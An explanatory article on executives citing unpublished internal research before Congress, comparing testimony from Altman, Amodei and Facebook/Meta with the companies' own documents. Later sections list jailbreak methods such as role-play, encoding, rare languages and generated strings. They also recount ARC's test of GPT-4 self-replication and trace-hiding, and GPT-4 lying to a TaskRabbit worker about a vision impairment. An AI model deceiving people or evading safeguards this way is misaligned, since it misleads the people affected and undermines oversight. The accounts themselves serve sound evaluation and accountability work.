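# AI company executives citing their firms' unpublished internal research before Congress

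## How company research enters a congressional hearing

AI company executives regularly testify before committees of the United States Congress, and some of their testimony relies on their firms' own research, such as tests of a model before release, attempts to make it misbehave, and consultations with outside specialists. The firms publish some of this research, summarise some of it and keep the rest private. Members hear the conclusions while deciding whether and how to regulate these firms, but they often cannot examine the methods or data.

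Two chief executives who testified before the same Senate subcommittee in 2023 differed in how much they let others check their companies' research. On May 16, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified about the safety of GPT-4, then its newest language model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) footnoted most of his test figures to specific pages of a document OpenAI had put online in March, so anyone could look up those figures and read how OpenAI described the tests. On July 25, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a six-month study of whether such models could help someone misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail", cited no paper or dataset for them, and offered a fuller private briefing to any interested senator.

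### What the firms test

The document cited in Altman's footnotes was a system card, in which a developer summarises the tests and safeguards of a model it releases. Much of it concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things in order to find its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to probe early versions of the model.

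OpenAI also ran evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a score. OpenAI gave the model prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then used human reviewers and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to estimate how often the model produced each one.

A red team can show that a model will give a dangerous answer without showing how much the answer helps. Uplift is a measure of that help. It is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Amodei did not use the word, but his study dealt with something close to it, since he stressed that certain steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook.

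### From the laboratory to the printed record

Any such test produces underlying data, meaning the prompts, outputs, scores, logs and protocols from which someone later draws the reported result. The people who decide on a release presumably work from a much shorter summary. Outsiders almost never see that summary, but Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, partly described how OpenAI made the decision. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a certain rate of refusals in one category of risk. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Individual outputs and disagreements among testers can easily be left out at this stage, and when the standard is convergence, there may be no number for an outsider to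 check.

A published summary has even less detail. OpenAI warned in the system card that it was "not comprehensive" and that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular harms. The card did not cover image capabilities or custom fine-tuning (further training of the model for a special purpose). OpenAI also conceded that its red-teamers mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that this had probably influenced what they looked for. In his written testimony, Altman mentioned the outside experts but left out the caveat about who they were.

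Lack of space does not explain omissions of this kind. Senate witnesses generally file written testimony at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees can also print charts and research materials. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the May hearing, includes an advocacy group's report of more than 1,200 pages. Amodei's statement was six pages long, and the biology study filled about one of them.

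Time is short in the oral statement, which by custom lasts about five minutes. Altman's left out all the percentages and sources in his written testimony. It also made broader claims. He told the senators that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests "than any other widely deployed model of similar capability", whereas in writing he had compared it only with OpenAI's own previous model. He had also written that OpenAI engages external experts "for feedback", but now spoke of "detailed reviews and independent audits". An audit normally implies that the auditor reaches its own conclusion and stands behind it, which is much more than giving feedback.

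In writing, Amodei forecast a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". In his oral summary, in the second of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) volumes, he gave the forecast without that condition, although he added soon afterwards that Anthropic had put mitigations into its own models. He also left out his written offer of a private briefing.

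Members then pass the finding on in their own words. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired both hearings, had read the July testimony in advance, and he said in his opening remarks that a number of the witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, perhaps less. Amodei had said two to three years. Questioning moves fast, with seven minutes per senator in each round at both hearings, and it can draw on material that nobody else in the room has. Late in the July session, Blumenthal brought up a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its model. He recalled that Amodei might have mentioned another company that used graduate students where Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts. Amodei replied that he did not want to call out any companies, so the official record does not name the other company and readers cannot check the comparison.

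In the last stage, after the hearing, members can send a witness written questions for the record. This is slower, but it gives them their best chance to recover details lost at earlier stages. The witness answers in writing, and the committee usually prints the exchange with the transcript. Four senators sent Altman questions in 2023, and he answered on June 22, five weeks after he testified. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for a list of OpenAI's evaluations for dangerous capabilities and the specific tests a model has to pass before release. Altman enclosed the system card and described the review process, but did not say what results a model needed to pass. Blumenthal kept the record of the July hearing open for two weeks for written questions, but the printed volume's table of contents lists none to Amodei and no answers from him. The Senate record of Altman's 2025 appearance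 before the Commerce Committee includes his replies to written questions from Roger Wicker and other senators.

### Five levels of disclosure

How much of a finding survives this journey depends mainly on what the company releases alongside it. There are five levels, which run from the most that the public can check to the least:

1. **Full method and data.** Outsiders have the protocol, the test materials and the results, and can repeat the test or reanalyse it. Neither Altman nor Amodei released this much for the results they cited in 2023.
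2. **Published summary.** Outsiders can compare the testimony with a document and criticise the design of the test as the company describes it, but they cannot rescore the outputs. A system card normally belongs here.
3. **Statement in testimony only.** The public has the conclusion and nothing beneath it, as with Amodei's biology study at the time of the hearing.
4. **Private briefing.** The company tells selected members or officials more than it says in public.
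5. **Nothing.** The company keeps the result to itself, and Congress may not know that the test took place.

A result stated to Congress counts as unpublished if outsiders cannot examine its method, test materials or data. Such a result can fall at any level below the first. By that standard, even Altman's footnoted figures are partly unpublished.

Private briefings rank below system cards because the public learns nothing from them, and the senator may have no independent expert at hand to test what the company says. This holds even though a senator in a closed room can learn far more than a reader of a system card. The same finding can fall at two levels. Amodei's study was a bare statement for the public and potentially a detailed briefing for any senator who asked. Some private contact is too informal to call a briefing. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers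 the evening before he testified, and the hearing record does not include what he told them.

### What binds a witness

Altman and Amodei both testified under oath because the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses. Other committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service, but sworn testimony is more common in investigations and confirmations.

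A witness who is not under oath cannot commit perjury, but lying may still be a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), the general false-statement law, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, covers congressional investigations and reviews whether or not the speaker is under oath. Courts have convicted both corporations and individuals under it. Perjury and false statements both ordinarily carry up to five years in prison.

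Prosecution under section 1001 is difficult because the prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and material, meaning capable of influencing the body that heard it, and that the speaker knew it was false and intended to deceive. Concealment counts only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury.

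These laws seem unlikely to reach most summaries of company research. Amodei testified that AI tools could fill in some steps of weapons production "incompletely and unreliably", which is too loose for any test result to plainly contradict. A witness who reports a favourable evaluation and omits an unfavourable one has usually said nothing false, and companies have no general duty to volunteer the rest. Even a word like "audits" has no settled meaning in the field, and Amodei told the same subcommittee that methods of testing and auditing were still in their infancy. The threat of prosecution probably deters witnesses from inventing results, but it does much less to make them give a complete account.

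Congress can also ask for the underlying data directly. Any member may write to a company, as Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, did when Meta released its LLaMA model. The company can answer in full, in part or not at all. A subpoena, by contrast, is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) lists subpoenas among Congress's investigative tools. The manual mainly covers oversight of federal agencies but describes itself as generally applicable to private firms too. The committee has to authorise a subpoena under its own rules, normally by majority vote, though most House committees let the chair decide. A minority-party senator who receives an evasive reply therefore needs support from the other party to get a subpoena.

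### Why firms hold material back

One of the three reasons companies usually give for not fully disclosing their research is that the details are hazardous. Amodei did not say why he described the findings only in general terms, but this was probably his reason. A list of the steps in weapons production that a model can supply, with the prompts that elicited them, would be useful to people trying to make such weapons.

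Trade secrecy is another reason companies keep research unpublished. Altman testified that OpenAI offers its most powerful models only as online services, partly to protect its intellectual property. This keeps the source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Test records may also reveal how a firm trains its models and where a product is weak.

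The remaining reason is privacy and security. OpenAI measured GPT-4's factual errors partly with real-world data that had drawn complaints of inaccuracy, and publishing such data in full could expose users' conversations. Security is also a concern when companies disclose information to the government. In his answers to the senators, Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for the most capable future models, but he called it "crucial" that any such system protect the information companies hand over.

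## Child-safety research at Facebook, Meta and OpenAI, 2021 to 2025

Congress can seldom compare an executive's account of internal research with the research itself. It could in 2021 because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave company documents to the Wall Street Journal and the Senate. Facebook, which owned Instagram, renamed itself Meta that October. The documents concerned social media rather than AI models, but Facebook's executives, like Altman and Amodei two years later, were questioned by members of Congress who had not seen most of the company's research.

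### Zuckerberg's testimony and the senators' request

On March 25, 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified at a House hearing on misinformation. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the senior Republican on the Energy and Commerce Committee, asked him whether too much time passively consuming content on screens harms children's mental health. He replied that he did not think the research was conclusive (U.S. House of Representatives transcript, 2021). He added that connecting with others through social apps "can have positive mental health benefits", and that passive consumption lacked those benefits but "isn't necessarily negative".

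McMorris Rodgers then asked whether Facebook had studied its products' effects on children's mental health. Zuckerberg said he believed it had. She put the same question to the heads of Twitter and Google, and her five minutes ran out before anyone described a finding. The committee's chairman, Frank Pallone, had got further a few minutes earlier because he could cite a leaked figure. He asked whether Zuckerberg knew of internal research that found 64 percent of members of certain extremist groups in Germany had joined through Facebook's recommendations. Zuckerberg tried to qualify the question, then said he had seen the study.

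House Republicans had also asked for the research on children in March, and McMorris Rodgers later said Facebook refused (Wyoming Public Media, 2021). On August 4, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sent Zuckerberg six questions in a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2021). They asked whether Facebook's research had ever found that its products could have a negative effect on young people's mental health, and whether the company would commit to releasing the results.

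Facebook's six-page response on August 17 left out its own studies, according to The Hill's *Facebook draws lawmaker scrutiny over Instagram's impact on teens*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook told the senators it kept internal research confidential so that employees could discuss problems frankly. Asked about negative effects, the company wrote that it was "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time is too much.

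Blumenthal later called that answer "simply untrue", which seems to go too far, since experts probably did lack a consensus on screen time. But nobody had asked whether there was one. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), he and five colleagues described Meta's answers over the years as "non-responsive or misleading", which fits the August reply better. The *Bronston* decision protects this kind of answer in a perjury case.

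### The design of the leaked surveys

The Journal published its article on the Instagram research in mid-September 2021. Most of the argument that followed was about two slide decks from late 2019, which were more than a year old when Zuckerberg testified.

One deck reported a survey of more than 22,000 Instagram users, both adults and teenagers, in six countries. Facebook explained the design in notes it later added to the slides. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about hard experiences in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or family stress, whether or not they were related to Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once then got follow-up questions about a single experience, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no impact.

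Because of this routing, fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the follow-up on body image. About a third of them said that Instagram made things worse, and the researchers wrote in a headline that "we" make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls. Fewer than 50 girls therefore gave the answer behind the most quoted finding of the affair. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of more than seven percentage points either way.

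The other deck drew on research in the United States and Britain. Researchers interviewed 40 teenagers at length, all recruited because they were struggling with body image, low mood or similar problems, and surveyed about 2,600 teenagers online. The interviews were the basis for the slide stating that teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, a reaction described there as "unprompted". Facebook later pointed out that the interviewers' guide included a question about how social media can make someone's mental health worse.

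A slide of the survey's findings on suicide gave figures of 6 percent for American teenagers and 13 percent for British teenagers. The Journal described these as the shares of teenagers with suicidal thoughts who traced them to Instagram. Facebook objected that the calculation left out everyone who had experienced problems but said that none of those problems began on Instagram. It estimated that this omission roughly doubled the percentages. In the whole survey, 16 respondents said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram.

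### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook set out its case four days before its head of safety was due to testify. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, made three main points: some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers, none of it measured cause and effect, and the slides highlighted the worst results because their purpose was to find things to fix. These points are fair. A slide deck written to draw attention to problems will overstate how common they are, and teenagers' opinions about how Instagram affected their mood don't measure its actual effect.

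Her complaint about the one-in-three figure is weaker. She wrote that the Journal had not made clear that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. But in the sentence she quoted, the Journal described the slide as summarising research about "teen girls who experience the issues", and Facebook itself wrote the headline that left out this condition.

Raychoudhury also cited favorable results from the same survey, writing that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who reported a problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. The table gives the five issues for which Facebook published percentages for girls. She left out the last "worse" figure in each of the bottom two rows, so those two figures are 100 minus the percentages for the other answers.

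| Issue the girls reported | Better | No impact | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |

Facebook was trying to argue both that the survey proved little and that it leaned positive. Either claim was reasonable alone, but if the sample is too small and unrepresentative to support "one in three", it can't support "11 of 12" either. In its notes on the slides, Facebook itself warned against generalising from any of these results and added that some of the gaps between "better" and "worse" may be statistical noise.

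### Davis before the Senate

Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, testified under oath to Blumenthal's consumer protection subcommittee on September 30. The evening before, Facebook had released the two decks with its notes attached. Blumenthal already had the decks from the whistleblower, along with other studies the company had not released.

In *Testimony of Antigone Davis*, Davis (2021) repeated the 11-of-12 result without naming the twelfth issue. She listed percentages for sadness, loneliness, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but omitted body image, the subject that had prompted the hearing. For suicidal thoughts, she gave the "better" and "no impact" shares but not the "worse" share, which she had included for the other three. The numbers were accurate, but the selection was misleading, and it is hard to attribute to oversight because Raychoudhury had discussed the body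 image result openly four days earlier.

One sentence in the written testimony comes closer to being false. Davis said it was "not true" that Facebook had hidden the research, because the company had talked publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of social media for more than a decade. Facebook had published some related work, including a paper on social comparison. But talking about a subject is different from disclosing a study of it. Six weeks earlier, the company had answered a direct request for its findings without supplying any, so it had hidden them in the ordinary sense of the word.

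Her spoken answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) were less precise. She told Blumenthal that more struggling girls find Instagram "helpful than not". The company's figures contradict this for anxiety, suicidal thoughts and body image, where most girls did not say Instagram helped. She later said "helpful than harmful", which is correct for every issue in the table except body image.

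Davis also told Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that about 0.5 percent of teenagers connected suicidal thoughts to Instagram, adding, "these are just teens who have that ideation". If she meant 0.5 percent of suicidal teenagers, she was badly wrong, because the figure was a share of everyone surveyed. Raychoudhury had put the same result at about 1 percent. The result was 16 of roughly 2,600 people, or 0.6 percent, so Davis's number was more accurate, though her description was more confusing.

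The senators also made mistakes, mostly by overstating the harm. Cruz said that 6 percent of American "users" traced a desire to kill themselves to Instagram, but that figure was a share of a small troubled group, not of all users. He then said Facebook had learned from the research that its products were making teenage girls more likely to kill themselves. No survey of this kind could show that, and Davis was right to answer that the research was not causal. She was also right to correct Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, who applied the one-in-three figure to all teenage girls.

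Davis's broader claim that the research was "not a bombshell" is defensible for the two decks, but much less so for the material that Facebook had not released, some of which Blumenthal read aloud. In a December 2020 survey of over 50,000 users, teenagers, women and people in Western countries reported more trouble with body image and appearance comparison on Instagram. An internal review had found "substantial evidence" that experiences on Instagram and Facebook make body dissatisfaction worse, particularly viewing attractive or filtered images of other people.

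These passages weaken the small-sample defence, which applied mainly to the studies Facebook had chosen to publish. A survey of 50,000 people still relies on self-reports, but it is far larger than a few dozen interviews. The passages also bear on Zuckerberg's testimony in March. He said only that connecting with other people "can" bring benefits, which is consistent with the decks, where many teenagers thought it did. His remark that passive consumption "isn't necessarily negative" is harder to defend, since looking at other people's pictures is a very passive way to use Instagram. It is uncertain whether he knew of the contrary findings. The Journal reported that a 2020 presentation to him cited the Instagram research, and Davis testified that she didn't know whether he was aware of it. His answer was probably selective, but nobody has shown that he knew it was.

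### What Facebook would not release

Davis told Cruz at the hearing that the suicide figures looked different "if you look at it more carefully". Cruz asked how he was supposed to do that when Facebook had not released all the research, and she referred him to Raychoudhury's blog post.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for the underlying data with all personal information removed, so that outsiders could analyse it, and tried several times to get a yes or no answer. Davis said the company was looking to release more research, had privacy obligations, and wanted to give external researchers access in some protected form. The privacy concern had some basis, because some of the groups were tiny and a teenager with suicidal thoughts might be identifiable from a few answers even without a name. That risk is a reason for controlled access by a few qualified researchers, but Davis offered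 no date or terms for it.

From then on, outsiders could at least read the two decks. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022), who study how children interact with computers, examined one of them and asked what it offered their field, working from the slides and Facebook's notes. Facebook had disclosed none of the research until a leak led it to publish a summary.

Three weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg that Davis "appears to have provided false or inaccurate testimony" about attempts to conceal research inside the company, according to Engadget's *Sen. Blumenthal says Zuckerberg needs to testify about Instagram and kids*. When he had asked her whether Facebook had locked its own employees out of the leaked documents, she had said that this was not her understanding and that she was the wrong person to ask. It is almost impossible to prosecute a witness for such a hedged answer,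 and the subcommittee could not rely on it either.

In November 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook executive, told the Senate that he had warned Zuckerberg and others in 2021 about what the company's own data showed. Six senators wrote in a letter that month that, according to the data, over half of Instagram users reported a bad or harmful experience each week and a quarter of young teenagers reported unwanted sexual advances. The senators demanded the related emails, several of which they knew about only because Massachusetts had quoted them in a lawsuit against Meta. When Zuckerberg returned to the Senate in January 2024, Hawley and Cruz pressed him on his claim that there was no evidence linking social media use to declines in teenage mental health, Fortune (2024) reported. His prepared remarks had said, more carefully, that existing scientific work had not shown a causal link. That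 was a reasonable reading of disputed research, but it left out what Meta's own users had told the company.

### Virtual reality research at Meta

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the dangers children face in virtual reality. In Sattizahn's best-known example, a teenage boy said during a family interview in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, while the child was using Meta's headset. Sattizahn said Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence.

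Meta called the allegations "nonsense" and said its critics had picked documents to fit a false narrative. It said its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

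Both sides could be telling the truth about the German interview, because a manager might order a deletion to comply with the law, to avoid an awkward record, or for both reasons. The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, since a company can approve 180 of them and still steer researchers away from the questions most likely to embarrass it. A single disturbing interview can't establish that Meta did so. If Sattizahn is right, the evidence that would decide this dispute no longer exists, whereas in 2021 the slides survived and anyone could check the testimony against them.

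The two episodes may be connected. The Washington Post reported, citing documents whistleblowers gave Congress, that Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children, within weeks of Haugen's disclosures. Researchers could involve lawyers, which might bring their work under attorney-client privilege, or describe their findings in vaguer terms. Facebook had told the senators in 2021 that confidentiality kept internal discussion frank. On this account, losing confidentiality made the discussion less frank, as the company had predicted, although Meta chose to respond by tightening its rules.

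Senators also wrote to Meta about children using Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality social platform. Their letter cited a legal complaint alleging that Meta had planned to open the platform to children as young as 10 without adequate safeguards for parental consent (Capitol Releases, 2025). They asked the company to explain if it disagreed.

### Hawley's request to OpenAI

A week after the Meta hearing, parents told another Senate hearing that ChatGPT had endangered their children. On September 18 Hawley wrote to Altman to demand documents and information about the chatbot's risks to children and teenagers, with an October deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). OpenAI did not immediately comment. Hawley asked for roughly what Blumenthal and Blackburn had asked of Facebook, but no whistleblower had supplied slides to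 compare with OpenAI's reply. He opened a separate investigation of the company in 2026.

On October 27, OpenAI publicly estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and count, and that its numbers might change as its methods improved.

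OpenAI also published results from an automated evaluation on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it disclosed that clinicians rating the same responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. This disclosure was useful because it shows how uncertain the standard behind the scores is.

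OpenAI volunteered more than Facebook had in August 2021, including a number that was bound to make alarming headlines. But it published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how it decided which conversations to count. The 0.15 percent covers users of all ages, whereas Hawley had asked about children and teenagers. Like the Instagram surveys, it measures how many people in distress are using the product and doesn't show whether the product made them better or worse.

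## OpenAI's test results for GPT-4, 2023 and 2024

Altman's 2023 testimony is easier to check than Facebook's 2021 testimony because OpenAI had already published the GPT-4 system card and a longer paper on the model's abilities, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Most of his claims have some basis in these documents, but two of his percentages are harder to find there than his footnotes suggest. The table compares each claim with the source Altman cited. OpenAI has revised the system card since the hearing, but his page references still lead to the right topics.

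| Altman's claim | Source he gave | What OpenAI's documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release | A blog post and page 19 of the system card | A statement that OpenAI spent six months on safety work |
| Outside experts red-teamed the model | Page 4 | The start of an account of the red-teaming |
| GPT-4 refuses disallowed requests more than 99% of the time | Pages 22 to 24 | A bar chart without printed values, and no figure of 99% |
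| GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer such requests | None | The same figure, on page 24 |
| GPT-4 is 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content | Page 25 | A chart of results on a public test, and no figure of 40% |
| The Alignment Research Center made a preliminary evaluation | Page 15 | A description of the test and its limits |
| GPT-4 is more truthful and better at refusing than any comparable model in wide use (spoken only) | None | One comparison with another company's model, on truthfulness |

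### Six months of testing

The dates support the claim about time. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month, and it released the model about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. But most of the testing was done on earlier versions. The outside experts worked with early models and unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, four days before release. The experts' findings therefore describe versions that customers never used, which is partly unavoidable because the purpose of red-teaming is to find faults for the company to fix.

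Altman testified that OpenAI spent the six months testing GPT-4 "before making it publicly available", but a later disclosure makes that claim look less complete. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of a new version of Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it. A limited trial in one country is arguably not a public release, so Altman's statement may be literally true, but a senator who heard it would have assumed that ordinary people could not use the model until the testing was over. Altman's written answers in June 2023 described the safety board's reviews but did not mention that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had run its test without one.

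OpenAI summarised the outside experts' findings and published selected examples. Cybersecurity specialists reported that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. It could draft realistic phishing messages when given background on a target. Its answers about weapons were often too vague or impractical to use, and longer answers tended to contain more errors. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool, started from a harmless leukaemia drug, and got the system to find related compounds that were for sale. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound the tester ordered arrived at their home.

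These findings are useful, and some are unflattering to OpenAI, but a reader can't tell how many attempts each one is based on or how often the testers disagreed. Altman told the senators only that the exercise had helped OpenAI understand the risks and find ways to address them.

### Refusing disallowed requests

Both refusal figures seem to come from OpenAI's in-house evaluations. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policies that defined a wrong answer and judged the outputs. It called the prompts "challenging" but did not give their number or wording with the results. It also said the evaluations concentrated on areas it was trying to fix through training. A good score therefore shows that the training worked on the kinds of request OpenAI had in mind, but it is weaker evidence about requests that nobody there had thought of.

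The 82 percent figure sounds larger than the change it describes. If both numbers came from the same test, GPT-4 answered fewer than 1 in 100 disallowed requests, and GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 5.6 in 100, since 1 is 18 percent of 5.6. Cutting failures by four-fifths is still a real improvement, but without a starting rate, a senator could not know whether failures had fallen from 50 in 100 to 9, or from 5 to about 1.

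Altman cited the 82 percent under the heading of children's safety, although OpenAI had described the test as covering disallowed content in general. Another result in the card was probably more relevant: GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm or medical advice, 29 percent more often than GPT-3.5 did. Altman mentioned this work but left out the number. An increase that large means GPT-3.5 had mishandled more than a fifth of these requests. OpenAI showed GPT-4's remaining error rate as a bar on a chart but did not publish the figure.

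A failure rate of 1 percent, though small for one user, produces many failures on a popular service. If people made a million disallowed requests a day, the model would answer 10,000 of them. The million is hypothetical because Altman did not say how many such requests ChatGPT received.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting an answer. Someone who tried 100 wordings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones, but attackers also learn from each refusal and don't choose their wordings at random.

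During 2023, researchers repeatedly got chatbots, including GPT-4, to answer requests they refused when asked plainly, by changing the wording. They used role-play, encoded the text, translated the request into a less common language, or added strings of characters that a computer had generated for the purpose. These results are consistent with the 99 percent figure, which describes performance on prompts that OpenAI picked, but they make it a poor guide to what a determined person could extract.

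OpenAI wrote in the technical report that its safeguards made bad behaviour harder to elicit but that "doing so is still possible". The revised card adds that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English. Altman also told the senators in his written testimony that the models could still produce disallowed content in some cases, and he described how OpenAI monitored for misuse.

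OpenAI also had decent reasons to keep its test prompts private. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the data that companies use to train later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and it dropped those results. Publishing prompts that defeat the safeguards is also hazardous. But neither concern applies to the number of prompts, the failure rate in each category or how often the human reviewers disagreed with the software, so OpenAI could have published those figures at little risk.

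### Factual accuracy

The 40 percent figure also appeared on OpenAI's product page for GPT-4, which attributed it to internal evaluations. It probably restates a result from the technical report. OpenAI tested models on nine sets of questions designed to elicit wrong answers, and scored the answers by whether they agreed with ideal human responses. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of GPT-3.5.

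A 19-point gain equals a 40 percent gain if GPT-3.5 answered 47.5 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 66.5 percent correctly. If that is where the number came from, GPT-4 still got about a third of the questions wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the questions difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use was presumably lower. But few people who heard that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely to be factual would have guessed that it failed a third of the test. Altman did warn the senators that ChatGPT's answers could be inaccurate, but he did not say how often.

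The page he cited has results from a different test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model can tell facts from appealing falsehoods. OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for an earlier version. Because the questions are public, outsiders can check this result more easily, but the model is also more likely to have memorised answers. Most of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on this test appeared only after OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on human feedback, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked that feedback data for TruthfulQA questions.

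According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman at the hearing, argued that a test is less accurate the more its contents overlap with a model's training data, and that outsiders did not know what was in GPT-4's. OpenAI had withheld all details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Marcus's objection is strong for public tests such as TruthfulQA and weaker for the private ones, which are less likely to have leaked but which outsiders can't examine.

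### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 was the closest thing in Altman's testimony to an independent check. The center (ARC), a nonprofit research group whose evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, tested whether the model could keep itself running and spread without human help.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the current one.

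GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself or acquiring resources. In one test, however, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. The final model could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, two of the areas where weaknesses had limited earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model it tested, though fine-tuning might have improved its performance on the tasks. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

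Altman accurately called the evaluation "preliminary", but he gave neither its result nor these limits. He offered it as an example of how independent experts validate OpenAI's safety work. A test of unreleased versions, with access on OpenAI's terms, is useful evidence about where the risks lie, but it doesn't validate the product that people were using in May 2023.

### The comparison with other companies' models

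Altman's spoken claim that GPT-4 outperformed every widely deployed model "of similar capability" had the least published support. OpenAI's documents compare GPT-4's refusals only with those of OpenAI's own older models. Their one outside comparison on truthfulness shows GPT-4 scoring higher on TruthfulQA than a language model from an Anthropic research paper. Neither document compares GPT-4's refusals or truthfulness with those of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Bard, although the public was using both by the time of the hearing.

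OpenAI may well have privately compared GPT-4 with other models, and GPT-4 may well have won. In that case, Altman's sentence reported an unpublished finding, and it was the only one of his test claims without a document that senators could consult. The words "of similar capability" also make the claim hard to disprove. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 considerably outperformed existing language models on standard tests, and if no other model was similarly capable, almost any statement comparing GPT-4 with such models would be true.

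OpenAI had a stronger result available, which Altman didn't cite. RealToxicityPrompts is a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments that researchers use to see how often a model continues a text with something toxic. GPT-4 did so 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5, a reduction of 89 percent. For this test, OpenAI published both rates, and anyone with access to the models could run the same prompts on GPT-4 and its competitors.

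### Kennedy's request for a list of tests

At the hearing, John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would impose if they were in charge. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, dangerous-capability tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits of whether it had met the required percentages. He said he could give Kennedy's office a long list of what to test for. Kennedy asked him to send it, and Altman promised he would.

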